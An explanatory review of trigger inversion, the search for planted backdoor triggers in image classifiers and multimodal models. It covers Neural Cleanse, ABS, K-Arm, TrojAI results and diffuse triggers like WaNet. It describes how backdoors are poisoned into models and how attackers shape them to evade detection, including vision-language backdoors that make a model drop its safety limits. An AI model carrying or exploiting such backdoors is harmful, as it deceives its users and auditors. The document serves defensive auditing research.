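# Can input optimization reliably surface planted triggers in multimodal models?

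## Backdoors, triggers and what it means to surface one

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that stays dormant until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger may be a sticker in a photograph, a faint pattern across a whole image, a word, a phrase or a circumstance. The target is the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present, such as a wrong label or a fixed sentence. On all other inputs, the model does what its owner expects. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

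Trigger inversion attempts to expose a backdoor by working backwards from the behaviour to the input. An auditor keeps the model's weights (the numbers set by training) fixed, starts with an arbitrary change to the input, and adjusts that change step by step until the hidden behaviour appears. The adjustments usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input brings the output closest to the suspected target. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is the best-known early version.

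How well trigger inversion works on other kinds of model is disputed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, for which evaluators built 19,264 test models, about half of them backdoored. The report calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it also calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Both assessments are partly relevant to multimodal models, which take in both images and text.

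### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They started with a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, where the clean images are always dark. They added the trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images, gave those copies the attacker's chosen label, and retrained the network on the original images and the copies together. This method, called data poisoning, left the network's architecture unchanged. With the single pixel, they tested all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered digits, while its error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17% higher than the original network's and in some cases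 slightly lower.

They then tested the attack on US traffic signs. They trained three networks to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a sticker on it about the size of a Post-it note. The sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the network. All three networks misread more than 90% of the stickered stop signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and a backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

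In the digit reader, Gu and colleagues also found that some first-layer filters, which detect small local patterns, had specialised in detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, where stickers appear at many sizes and angles. But near the end of its image-processing layers, three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was present. The network had learned its ordinary task and, in the same weights, a second and much smaller one. Inversion may work because training has made the same change to almost any stop sign produce the wrong answer, and a search can look for that change.

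Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because a buyer checks accuracy on held-out images, none of which carries the sticker that triggers it. Guessing at triggers doesn't help much either. Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that a language model's vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) and that a trigger can be several tokens long. Three tokens allow over a hundred trillion combinations. Retraining the model for a new task also doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of the backdoored network to classify Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

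### What the auditor has to work with

The auditor receives a finished model from a vendor or a public repository and must decide whether to trust it. The auditor has the model's weights, and so can run it and compute gradients, and also has a few clean inputs. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) specifies only these two things. The auditor has no triggered inputs, cannot see the poisoned data, and does not know the backdoor's target or whether a backdoor exists. Judging the model under these conditions is called model-level detection. It differs from screening the training data, which the auditor usually cannot see. Such screening would also miss a backdoor that someone inserted after training by editing the weights. Model-level detection also differs from screening inputs as they arrive, which can reveal a backdoor only once someone tries to use it.

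Published experiments often give the auditor more than this. Khilar's method, which reads weights rather than searching over inputs, needs the trusted base model from which the suspect was trained and a handful of clean models trained from the same base. These reference models are often available when the suspect is a fine-tuned open model, but are often missing otherwise. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest whose organisers gave participants all 100 target strings and the triggers for 20 of them. Knowing what the model will say when triggered makes the auditor's problem far easier.

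### Two kinds of multimodal model

CLIP-type models, named after OpenAI's CLIP, have two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, in a shared space. Training on a batch of captioned images moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, compares each training step to a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example per class.

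To classify a picture with such a model, a user writes every candidate class into a template such as "A photo of a {object}", the example in the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), and encodes the resulting sentences. The model computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each sentence's vector, a measure of how closely the two point in the same direction. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

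p(k) = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

s_k is the similarity between the picture and sentence k, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The user supplies the list of classes as text, so a backdoor in a CLIP-type model has no fixed output label to target. It instead shifts the embedding of a triggered image towards the embedding of the attacker's chosen text. *InverTune* (2025) gives this dependence on the relative positions of image and text embeddings as a reason why inversion methods for classifiers do not transfer directly.

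Generative vision-language models answer in free text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, describes their usual three-part design. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a projection module maps those vectors into the space a language model uses to represent words. The language model then generates the answer one token at a time, based on the image, the user's prompt and the tokens already generated. The trigger can be in the image, the prompt or both.

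The targets are also more varied, and only some of them are fixed strings. In the benchmark, a triggered model may refuse with a stock sentence, append an advertisement to a normal answer, drop its safety limits, swap one concept for another, or describe every picture as if it were one picture the attacker chose.

### Four grades of success

"Finding the backdoor" can mean four things, and papers are not always clear about which one was done. The least demanding is flagging, where the auditor concludes that the model is backdoored, perhaps without knowing what the backdoor does. Naming the target means also identifying the hidden behaviour, for example that some trigger makes the model read stop signs as speed limit signs. Activation means producing an input that sets off the behaviour. Recovery means reconstructing the trigger the attacker planted. A method need not achieve these in order,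 since an optimizer can happen to find an activating input and so reveal the target.

In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) found that a search can activate a backdoor without recovering the planted trigger. They trained ten traffic-sign classifiers, each with its own trigger, a random patch of two by two pixels (twelve numbers). Their search looks for a patch that makes the network give nearly the same answer on every image, so it doesn't require guessing the target class. They ran it 50 times on each network from different starting points. The runs ended in different patches, usually forming four to six clusters per network. Only some resembled the planted patch, but all were equally effective at sending images to the target class. Harikumar and colleagues suggest that when a network must give one label to two very different sets of images,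 real members of the class and patched images from other classes, it also gives that label to the region between them, and that many unplanned patches move images into that region.

The closest of the 50 patches came near the original, with an average error of 0.17 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. But Harikumar and colleagues could identify it only by comparing the patches with the original. An auditor would have several families of working patches and no way to tell which one the attacker used. The same method made no mistakes in flagging backdoored networks, separating 50 of them from 50 clean ones on each of two datasets.

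Whether it is necessary to recover the planted trigger itself depends on the purpose. Any input that reliably exposes planted behaviour is enough to reject a model, but a substitute could be useless for filtering the attacker's sticker out of incoming images or working out who might have planted it. Recovery is also a matter of degree. *TABOR* (2019) describes a reconstructed trigger that covered the planted one but was larger, so it detected the backdoor correctly but restored the trigger rather poorly. Khilar argues that training a model on one trigger phrase plausibly makes close variants work too, in which case the exact string may not be recoverable even in principle.

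### Measuring success

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying a trigger on which the model gives the target output. Researchers use it for both planted triggers and triggers found by search. It means little without the rate on the same inputs without the trigger. In the *BackdoorVLM* tests of whether a backdoor makes a model drop its safety limits, the unpoisoned version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, gave the harmful response 35.6% of the time. After poisoning with a small image patch as the trigger, the rate with the patch present was 32.3%, which does not indicate a working backdoor. When the trigger was a faint image blended over the whole picture, the poisoned model gave the harmful response 95.4% of the time with the trigger and 0.0% without it.

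Detection metrics are calculated over models, whereas ASR is calculated over inputs. Precision is the share of flagged models that are backdoored, and recall is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags. (Maloyan and colleagues use "recall" to mean the textual overlap between recovered and planted triggers.) *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports a precision of 87.30% and a recall of 91.67% for its detector on CLIP in one attack setting. Precision depends heavily on how common backdoors are among the tested models. If half of them were backdoored, those figures would imply false alarms on about 13% of clean models. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about one flag in fifteen would be correct in a repository where one model in a hundred is backdoored.

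Both measures also depend on the auditor's threshold for raising a flag, unlike the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or ROC-AUC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The TrojAI programme first scored detectors on their stated probabilities, but this penalised confident errors so heavily that teams spent their effort on calibration and clipping extreme values. The programme then adopted AUROC, which removed that incentive. AUROC still doesn't show whether an auditor with one suspect model and no labelled examples could choose a sensible threshold.

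### Five conditions

For input search to surface a planted trigger reliably, five things have to be true.

1. The trigger lies in the space searched. A search over small patches cannot return a sepia tint. Reese and colleagues included colour filters of that kind among their triggers, and they note that such filters defeat the assumption, common in inversion methods, that a trigger is compact.

2. The auditor can write the target as a loss, a number that falls as the output approaches the target. With 43 classes of traffic sign, an auditor can try each in turn. For a CLIP-type model the candidates are all possible texts. For a model that answers freely they are all possible answers, and "stops observing its safety limits" is not any single one of them.

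3. The optimizer can reach the trigger. Pixel values vary smoothly, and gradients run all the way back to them. Text comes in discrete tokens with nothing in between, so a gradient can only hint at which token to try next.

4. The result differs from what the same search yields on a clean model. Optimization can force errors out of honest networks as well, and some carry natural triggers, patterns that behave like planted ones though nobody has tampered with the model. Harikumar and colleagues found no patch that came close to unifying the answers of their clean classifiers. Reese and colleagues, by contrast, had major trouble with false positives throughout their programme. Their experience should probably count for more, since it spans thousands of models and many tasks, where Harikumar and colleagues tested one small architecture on two datasets of tiny images.

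5. All of this holds when the attacker has prepared for the search. Inversion methods are public, and an attacker can train a model against them. One technique from the TrojAI teams, GRASP, reshapes the model's response around the trigger so that gradient-based search misses it while the trigger goes on working.

When a search finds no trigger, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the model has no backdoor or the search missed it because the trigger was a type the search didn't cover, such as a tint, the auditor chose the wrong target, or the optimizer got stuck.

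## How trigger inversion works on image classifiers

Image classifiers are the easiest models to search for triggers, because their inputs are continuous and an auditor can test their labels one by one. Neural Cleanse introduced a working procedure for this search in 2019, and most later methods are variations on it.

### One search for each label

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, looks for the shortcut that a backdoor creates. Making a clean network classify every image as a speed-limit sign would require painting over a large part of each image, but in a backdoored network a small sticker is enough. The smallest change that makes the network assign the attacker's label to every image therefore can't be larger than the planted trigger, and it should be far smaller than the equivalent change for any other label. Neural Cleanse estimates the smallest change for each label and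 checks whether one is abnormally small.

The optimizer needs a description of the trigger that it can adjust in small steps. Neural Cleanse uses a pattern p, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and sets how strongly the pattern covers the image x there. The stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where m is 0 the image stays as it was. At 0.1 the pixel keeps 90% of its original value. A real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't, but without the values in between there would be no gradient for the optimizer to follow.

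For a suspected target label t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

CE(t, f(x′)) + λ·‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the classifier's output for the stamped image. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to t, so it is close to zero when the classifier is confident in t and grows as that probability falls. ‖m‖₁ is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values, so a fully opaque patch of four by four pixels has a norm of 16. Without this second term, the optimizer could simply paint a picture of a speed-limit sign over the whole image. The weight λ balances the two aims. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the mask shrinks while more than 99% of the clean images still go to t.

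At each step, the search stamps the current trigger on the clean images, runs them through the network, and adjusts m and p slightly to lower the loss. When the loss stops falling, the search starts again with the next label. A classifier with 43 labels yields 43 candidate triggers, each with its own mask norm.

### The outlier test

Every search returns a mask, so the auditor needs a rule for how small a mask must be to count as suspicious. Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes across the model's labels using the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread.

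Suppose a classifier has seven labels and the searches end with mask norms of 20, 90, 98, 100, 104, 108 and 116. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 80, 10, 2, 0, 4, 8 and 16, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 8. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution, gives 11.9. The label with norm 20 is 80 below the median, so its score, which Wang and colleagues call the anomaly index, is 80 / 11.9, or about 6.7. Neural Cleanse flags any label with a norm below the median and a score above 2, so it flags this label but not the one with norm 90, which scores 0.8.

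Medians matter here because an outlier barely moves them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the norm of 20 would lower the mean to 91 and raise the standard deviation to 32, so the same label would score only 2.2.

### What Neural Cleanse recovered

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They poisoned four of the models themselves, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, with triggers designed to strongly excite chosen neurons and covering 7% of the image. All six backdoored models scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2.

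The method was less precise at identifying the label the attacker had chosen. In a backdoored model that recognises 1,283 faces from YouTube videos, it flagged the right label and 23 clean ones. If mask norms followed a normal distribution, about 29 clean labels in a model of that size would pass the threshold by chance. The method flagged none in the clean version of the same model, so chance may not be the whole explanation, but a threshold of 2 leaves little margin against false positives when comparing a thousand labels.

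The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the planted ones, making the classifier assign the target label to more than 97.5% of images. How closely they resembled the planted triggers depended on the attack.

| Backdoored model | Labels | Mask norm of planted trigger | Mask norm of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
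| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, neuron-based attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, neuron-based attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four poisoned models, the search found a pattern that looked roughly like the planted square and appeared in the same corner. In the two neuron-based models, the pattern looked different, appeared elsewhere in the image, and had about a tenth to a sixth of the planted trigger's norm. It activated the backdoor without matching the planted trigger, as Harikumar and colleagues also found with their tiny patches.

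This mattered when Wang and colleagues tried to repair the face model with the square trigger. They removed 30% of the neurons in one layer, choosing those that the recovered trigger excited most. The recovered trigger then worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted one still worked on 87.3%. An auditor who tested the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought it a success. Retraining the model to label images correctly despite the recovered trigger cut the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

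### Deciding where to search

Running a search for every label is slow. On the YouTube model, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the full scan took 5.2 hours. A full scan of the larger face models could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues proposed running every search for a few steps, then finishing only the most promising ones. This cut the YouTube scan to 1.3 hours, but it works only if the backdoor's true target label looks promising early. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that this shortcut averaged just 58% accuracy on models from the first four TrojAI rounds, where about half the models were backdoored.

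Trigger inversion takes much more computation if the trigger works only on images from one class, as with a sticker that affects only stop signs. The auditor must then search every pair of source and target labels, which means 1,806 pairs for 43 labels and 999,000 for 1,000 labels.

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) looks inside the network first, so it doesn't have to go through the labels one by one. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) assumed that training on a trigger leaves at least one neuron whose activation can produce the target label by itself. Their method runs a clean image through the network and varies one neuron's activation while holding the other neurons in the layer fixed. If some level of activation raises one label far above the others for every clean image, the neuron becomes a suspect. ABS then optimizes a trigger for each of the ten strongest suspects. The loss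 rewards high activation of the suspect neuron and penalises both a large mask and changes to the neuron's neighbours.

The last step filters out ordinary neurons. Most neurons in a trained network share inputs with others, so no change to the image can drive one of them to the required level without affecting the rest. A neuron that training has tied to a trigger is easier to activate on its own. ABS stamps each reconstructed trigger on clean images not used in the search and treats a high success rate as evidence of a backdoor.

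Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using one clean image per label. The triggers it reconstructed from backdoored models succeeded on 77% to 100% of held-back images. For clean models, the highest success rate was 80%, in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some of the patterns reconstructed from those classifiers resembled deer antlers and caused them to label other pictures as deer. No single cut-off would therefore have separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones, but a different cut-off for each task would have.

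They also compared ABS with Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10 classifiers with triggers in pixel space, Neural Cleanse detected between 7% and 27% of the backdoored models when it had one image per label, and between 60% and 73% when it had the full training set. The triggers ABS reconstructed had average success rates of 98% to 100%. ABS probably did perform better, but the two sets of figures measure different things. Most of the planted triggers also covered about 6% of the image, a size at which Neural Cleanse was already failing on CIFAR-10. The difference in running time is easier to interpret. On one traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels, ABS took about nine minutes and Neural Cleanse more than eight hours.

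K-Arm, by Shen and colleagues, returns to searching over labels but divides the effort more efficiently. Its name refers to a problem in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. The gambler must divide a limited number of pulls between trying new machines and returning to good ones. In K-Arm, each arm is a search for one target label or one pair of source and target labels.

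K-Arm optimizes every arm for two short rounds, then works on one arm per round, chosen at random in 30% of rounds and by highest score in the rest. The score favours arms whose masks have been shrinking fast and, later on, arms whose masks are already small. A true target that starts badly can therefore still catch up. In samples of 100 backdoored models from each of the four TrojAI rounds, the true target had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of models after the first two rounds of optimization, but in about 90% by the end.

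One addition that made the method practical is K-Arm's screening step, which drops labels that rarely rank high on clean images. This works because poisoned training images show ordinary objects, such as stop signs or faces, but carry the target label, so the network learns to associate the objects' ordinary features with the target too. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, screening cut the candidate labels from 1,000 to 20 in the search for a trigger that works on all classes.

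The other addition is a symmetry check. If two classes look alike, a small natural feature can turn images of one into the other, and a similar feature usually works in reverse. There is no reason to expect this of a planted trigger, so K-Arm searches in both directions and favours pairs where only one direction is easy. In TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, the check raised accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91%. Scheduling the searches contributed even more. Without either addition, K-Arm classified 76–82% of the models in these rounds correctly, against 51–58% for the shortcut of completing searches only for labels that look promising early. Shen and colleagues note that exhaustive searching can even do harm, because a long search on a clean label often ends in a small natural feature that looks like a trigger.

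K-Arm also replaces the outlier test with a fixed cut-off. It flags a TrojAI model if the smallest mask has a norm below 300, on images of about 50,000 pixels. The team tested the effect of this cut-off on 40 models already known to be clean or trojaned. An auditor with one unfamiliar model has no such set, and a cut-off that suits traffic signs on street backgrounds may not suit faces.

### Improving the search itself

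Neural Cleanse often returns a faint trigger spread across much of the image when a compact patch would work. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, attribute this to the product m·p. The optimizer has to adjust m and p together, and it gets stuck in local optima, which are solutions that no small step improves. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, a Neural Cleanse trigger altered 725 pixels and worked on 66% of images. Most of the changes were slight, but the trigger failed when they were removed.

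Their method, Pixel Backdoor, has no mask. Each pixel gets one variable, a, for making it brighter and another, b, for making it darker:

x′ = clip(x + c·g(a) − c·g(b)), where g(z) = (tanh z + 1) / 2

The constant c is the largest possible pixel value, and clip keeps the result within the valid range. The function g maps any number to one between 0 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. A penalty on the total change pushes the changes to most pixels towards the flat end at zero, where they tend to stay. If a single variable covered both directions, "no change" would be at the steepest part of the curve, and the optimizer would rarely settle there. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the new search found a trigger of 39 pixels that worked on 83% of images.

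The difference was larger on ImageNet, in a test on a clean network. Across eight pairs of classes, Neural Cleanse triggers altered more than 25,000 pixels, about half the image, and worked on 42% of unseen images on average. Pixel Backdoor triggers altered between 432 and 822 pixels and worked on 62%. The result shows that Pixel Backdoor is a better optimizer, and that a better optimizer finds smaller triggers even where nobody planted any. That may be why the gain in detection was modest. When Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm and ran it on 300 TrojAI models, accuracy rose by 2%, from close to 90%.

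SmoothInv, introduced in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023), converts the backdoored classifier into a smoothed version that resists small perturbations before optimizing the image. Following an ordinary classifier's gradient from a single image tends to produce noise that makes the network misclassify that image but is meaningless to a person. The gradients of perturbation-resistant classifiers tend to produce recognisable features of the target class, which include the trigger if the classifier is backdoored.

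To get such gradients without retraining the model, SmoothInv makes 40 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the classifier's outputs. It then takes 400 gradient steps towards the suspected target class on this averaged classifier, while keeping the total change to the image within a fixed limit. Because the limit fixes the size of the change, Sun and Kolter can't use size to identify the target, so they add the change to other images instead. A change that exploits a backdoor should work on those too, whereas one made for an ordinary class rarely does.

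SmoothInv was tested on four backdoored classifiers whose planted triggers ranged from a single pixel to a 1,126-pixel polygon, with results averaged over ten starting images. With the target class known, its reconstructed triggers succeeded on 88.0% to 99.5% of images, using the best of eight settings for each starting image. Neural Cleanse, also working from one image, succeeded on at most 16%. Pixel Backdoor ranged from 10.8% to 43.2%. For two of the classifiers, SmoothInv's reconstruction clearly outperformed the planted trigger, in one case working on 88% of images compared with 54%.

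SmoothInv identified the correct target class in all four models. Because all four had backdoors, the test can't provide a false-alarm rate, and Sun and Kolter leave detecting whether a model has a backdoor to future work. They did show that one clean image can be enough to activate a patch backdoor once the auditor suspects the right class.

### The TrojAI competitions

The first four rounds of IARPA's TrojAI programme were a tougher test because the organisers ran each detector on their own server against hidden models. The models classified artificial traffic signs placed on street photographs. The trigger was either a coloured polygon or an Instagram-style filter, and some backdoors affected only one class of sign. The hidden test sets held 100 to 288 models each.

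The organisers scored the detectors' probabilities by cross-entropy, where lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.693. The target was 0.348, which *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) equates to an accuracy of roughly 91%.

K-Arm met the target in three of the four rounds and narrowly missed it in the other, with a score of 0.35. It ranked first twice and second twice. Its AUROC was 0.90 or 0.91 in every round, so it still rated a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one in about one in ten pairs. The older methods did badly. Neural Cleanse ran out of time in every round. ABS reached an AUROC of 0.70 in round 1 but only 0.48 to 0.56 in later rounds, where its cross-entropy was worse than always answering 50%. ABS had done much better in its own paper, where its designers chose the attacks.

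These leaderboard scores deserve more weight than most of the comparisons in the methods' own papers, because ABS, K-Arm, Pixel Backdoor and BEAGLE all come from overlapping teams at Purdue University, which ran many of those comparisons themselves. But entrants in the competition had a lot of help. Cheng and colleagues point out that before each round the organisers disclosed the types of trigger, their range of sizes and where they might appear. Teams also received more than a thousand labelled models to practise on. Scanners commonly kept a separate loss for each known kind of attack and tried them one after another.

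Cheng and colleagues measured how a mismatch between the loss and the attack affects detection, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger. Neural Cleanse classified 88% of the models correctly when the trigger was a patch that worked on every class. When the patch worked on only one class, accuracy fell to 53%, about the same as guessing, and it was no better on colour filters.

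Over the longer run of the programme, inversion still had the best record. According to *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), inversion methods won nine of 11 rounds and methods that analyse the weights won the other two. That count includes rounds on language models, so it doesn't measure success on images alone. The paper's explanation is that backdoors made by ordinary poisoning respond to many near-variants of the trigger, which gives the optimizer a wide area to aim for.

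All these results date from 2023 or earlier, and the classifiers were small by current standards. The teams tested inversion against patch triggers whose general form they knew in advance, and the best methods were right about nine times in ten.

### What the method assumes

Detection by mask size works only if the planted trigger is small compared with the change a clean label would need. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic-sign classifier beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, its recovered mask was no smaller than those of clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The limit depends on the task. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the YouTube face model but only 18% in the digit reader, because turning every image into one of ten digits takes less change than turning every image into one of 1,283 faces. In Liu and colleagues'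 tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse missed every trigger larger than 6% of the image.

The search also looks for one fixed pattern, with the same colours in the same places in every image. It can't represent a filter, a warp or a trigger that changes from image to image, though it sometimes finds a fixed pattern that activates such a backdoor anyway. If the attacker plants several triggers for one label, a single run will probably find only one. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same label, each a white square in a different position, and needed three rounds of searching and repair to disable them all.

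Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on images of any class. Searching pairs of classes removes this assumption, but the number of searches then grows with the square of the number of classes. K-Arm makes this search practical for dozens of classes and, with its screening step, for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It still needs a list of classes to start from, and CLIP-type models don't come with one. Researchers have since applied both Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor to these models.

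Finally, the outlier test is designed to find one odd label among many normal ones. Suppose the attacker of the seven-label classifier had planted backdoors for four labels, and the mask norms were 18, 20, 22, 24, 104, 108 and 116. The median would now be 24 and the MAD 6, and the smallest mask would score only 0.7. The unusual labels would be the three clean ones, which the test does not flag because their masks are large. In practice the test fails well before most labels are backdoored. On the traffic-sign model, it became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had a backdoor. The search still recovered a trigger resembling the planted one for every backdoored label, but there were too many small masks for the test to flag them as outliers.

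## Triggers spread over the image or different for each input

Neural Cleanse and its closest successors search for a single fixed pattern that covers a small part of the image. An attacker can place a trigger outside that search space by spreading it thinly over the whole image, moving pixels instead of painting over them, or giving each image its own trigger. Researchers published several such designs between 2017 and 2021. Inversion methods that search other spaces followed from 2022. They find many triggers that Neural Cleanse misses, but some also raise many more false alarms.

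### Five trigger designs

The blended attack (2017) faintly mixes a fixed picture, such as a cartoon cat, into each triggered image. At 10% opacity, each pixel keeps 90% of its own value and takes the rest from the added picture. The SIG attack (2019) adds a sine wave to the pixel values, which produces faint, regular stripes. Both triggers are diffuse, meaning they spread over the whole image.

In *WaNet* (2021), Nguyen and Tran warp the image slightly. Each pixel takes its colour from a point a short distance away, and a smooth field sets the direction and distance at each position. The field is the same for every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image's content. Nguyen and Tran found that networks are very good at detecting such warps, which people are bad at noticing. They also found that networks could learn the small pixel artefacts left by the warping instead of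 the warp itself. The full attack also alters the training procedure, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

The input-aware attack (2020) uses a generative network to draw a separate trigger for each image. Ideally for the attacker, a trigger drawn for one image doesn't work on others, so a defender who finds one learns little about the rest. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that the attack's designers used to check whether this holds. ISSBA (2021) also uses a generative network to give each image its own trigger, and makes the trigger invisible.

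### What a mask can represent

Neural Cleanse builds a triggered image as x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where x is the original image, m is the mask and p is the pattern. The new value of a pixel depends only on its old value and on the mask and pattern at that position. In a warp, it depends on neighbouring pixels. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5 in two photographs, and the warp replaces it with the pixel to its left, which has brightness 0.9 in one photograph and 0.1 in the other. The formula gives the pixel the same value in both photographs, whatever m and p are, so no mask and pattern can reproduce the warp.

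A sine wave fits the formula only approximately, because it adds the same amount to a given pixel whether the pixel is light or dark, while the formula's change, m·(p − x), depends on the pixel's original value x.

A mask can represent a blended overlay exactly, with m equal to the opacity at every pixel, but the L1 penalty pushes the optimizer away from such a mask. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, an overlay at 10% opacity has a mask norm of 102, compared with 16 for an opaque patch of four by four pixels. Even if the optimizer returns the overlay's mask, the outlier test may not flag it.

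If the search for the planted label in the previous section's seven-label classifier had ended with a mask norm of 95 instead of 20, the norms would be 90, 95, 98, 100, 104, 108 and 116. The median would still be 100, but the MAD would fall to 5, or 7.4 after multiplication by 1.4826. The planted label would score 5 / 7.4, or about 0.7, far below the threshold of 2, so the model would pass. The clean label with norm 90 would look more suspicious, with a score of 1.3.

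Overlays are easier to catch in practice than this arithmetic suggests. The search doesn't have to return the whole overlay, because a smaller and more opaque pattern may activate the same backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 classifiers of three architectures. It flagged 59 of 60 models with blended triggers, 34 of 60 with WaNet triggers, none of 60 with input-aware triggers and none of 60 clean models.

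The quality of the recovered triggers follows the same pattern. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) applied Neural Cleanse to a CIFAR-10 classifier for each attack and tested the recovered triggers on unseen images. They worked on about 90% of images for blended and SIG backdoors, but on only 62% for WaNet.

The mask formula therefore fails, as expected, on triggers that vary with the image, while a fixed overlay is often detectable. Detection depends on the scanner, however. In tests by Cheng and colleagues on two datasets, ABS missed 15 of 60 models with blended triggers and 59 of 60 with SIG triggers. In the SIG models, the patterns it recovered worked on roughly half to two-thirds of images, below the 88% that ABS required to flag a model. The WaNet results also weaken Nguyen and Tran's original claim that no existing algorithm could recognise their backdoor.

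### A search tuned to one attack

Cheng and colleagues used ABS to show how much detection depends on guessing the type of trigger. ABS has one setting for patches and another for colour filters. The filter setting replaces the mask and pattern with a linear formula for changing colours, and searches for its coefficients. The table adds WaNet triggers and the scanners ABS and BEAGLE to the previous section's comparison, and gives the share of models each scanner classified correctly. "Nashville" and "Toaster" are Instagram filters.

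| Scanner | Patch, all classes | Patch, one class | Nashville | Toaster | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch setting | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter setting | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

Switching to the filter setting raised accuracy on the Nashville filter from 68% to 90% but lowered it on single-class patches from 83% to 58%. The setting didn't cover all filters, because its formula can express Nashville's simple linear colour change but not Toaster's effect. On a WaNet model, Neural Cleanse found a trigger so large that it was indistinguishable from a natural feature of the target class, while the filter setting found one that worked on only 20% of images.

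BEAGLE, the method in the last row, learns what to look for from earlier attacks. For each type of trigger, Cheng and colleagues gave it three other backdoored models with ten triggered images each. BEAGLE splits each image into an estimated clean picture and an estimated trigger, then summarises the triggers statistically and adds a matching penalty to the search. For the polygon patches in the TrojAI competition, it estimated an average size of 1,317 pixels, so the search penalises any mask smaller than 1,033 or larger than 1,600 pixels. The search is still needed because each model has its own trigger. Cheng and colleagues classified only 58% of the WaNet set correctly when they instead stamped the extracted triggers on images for new models.

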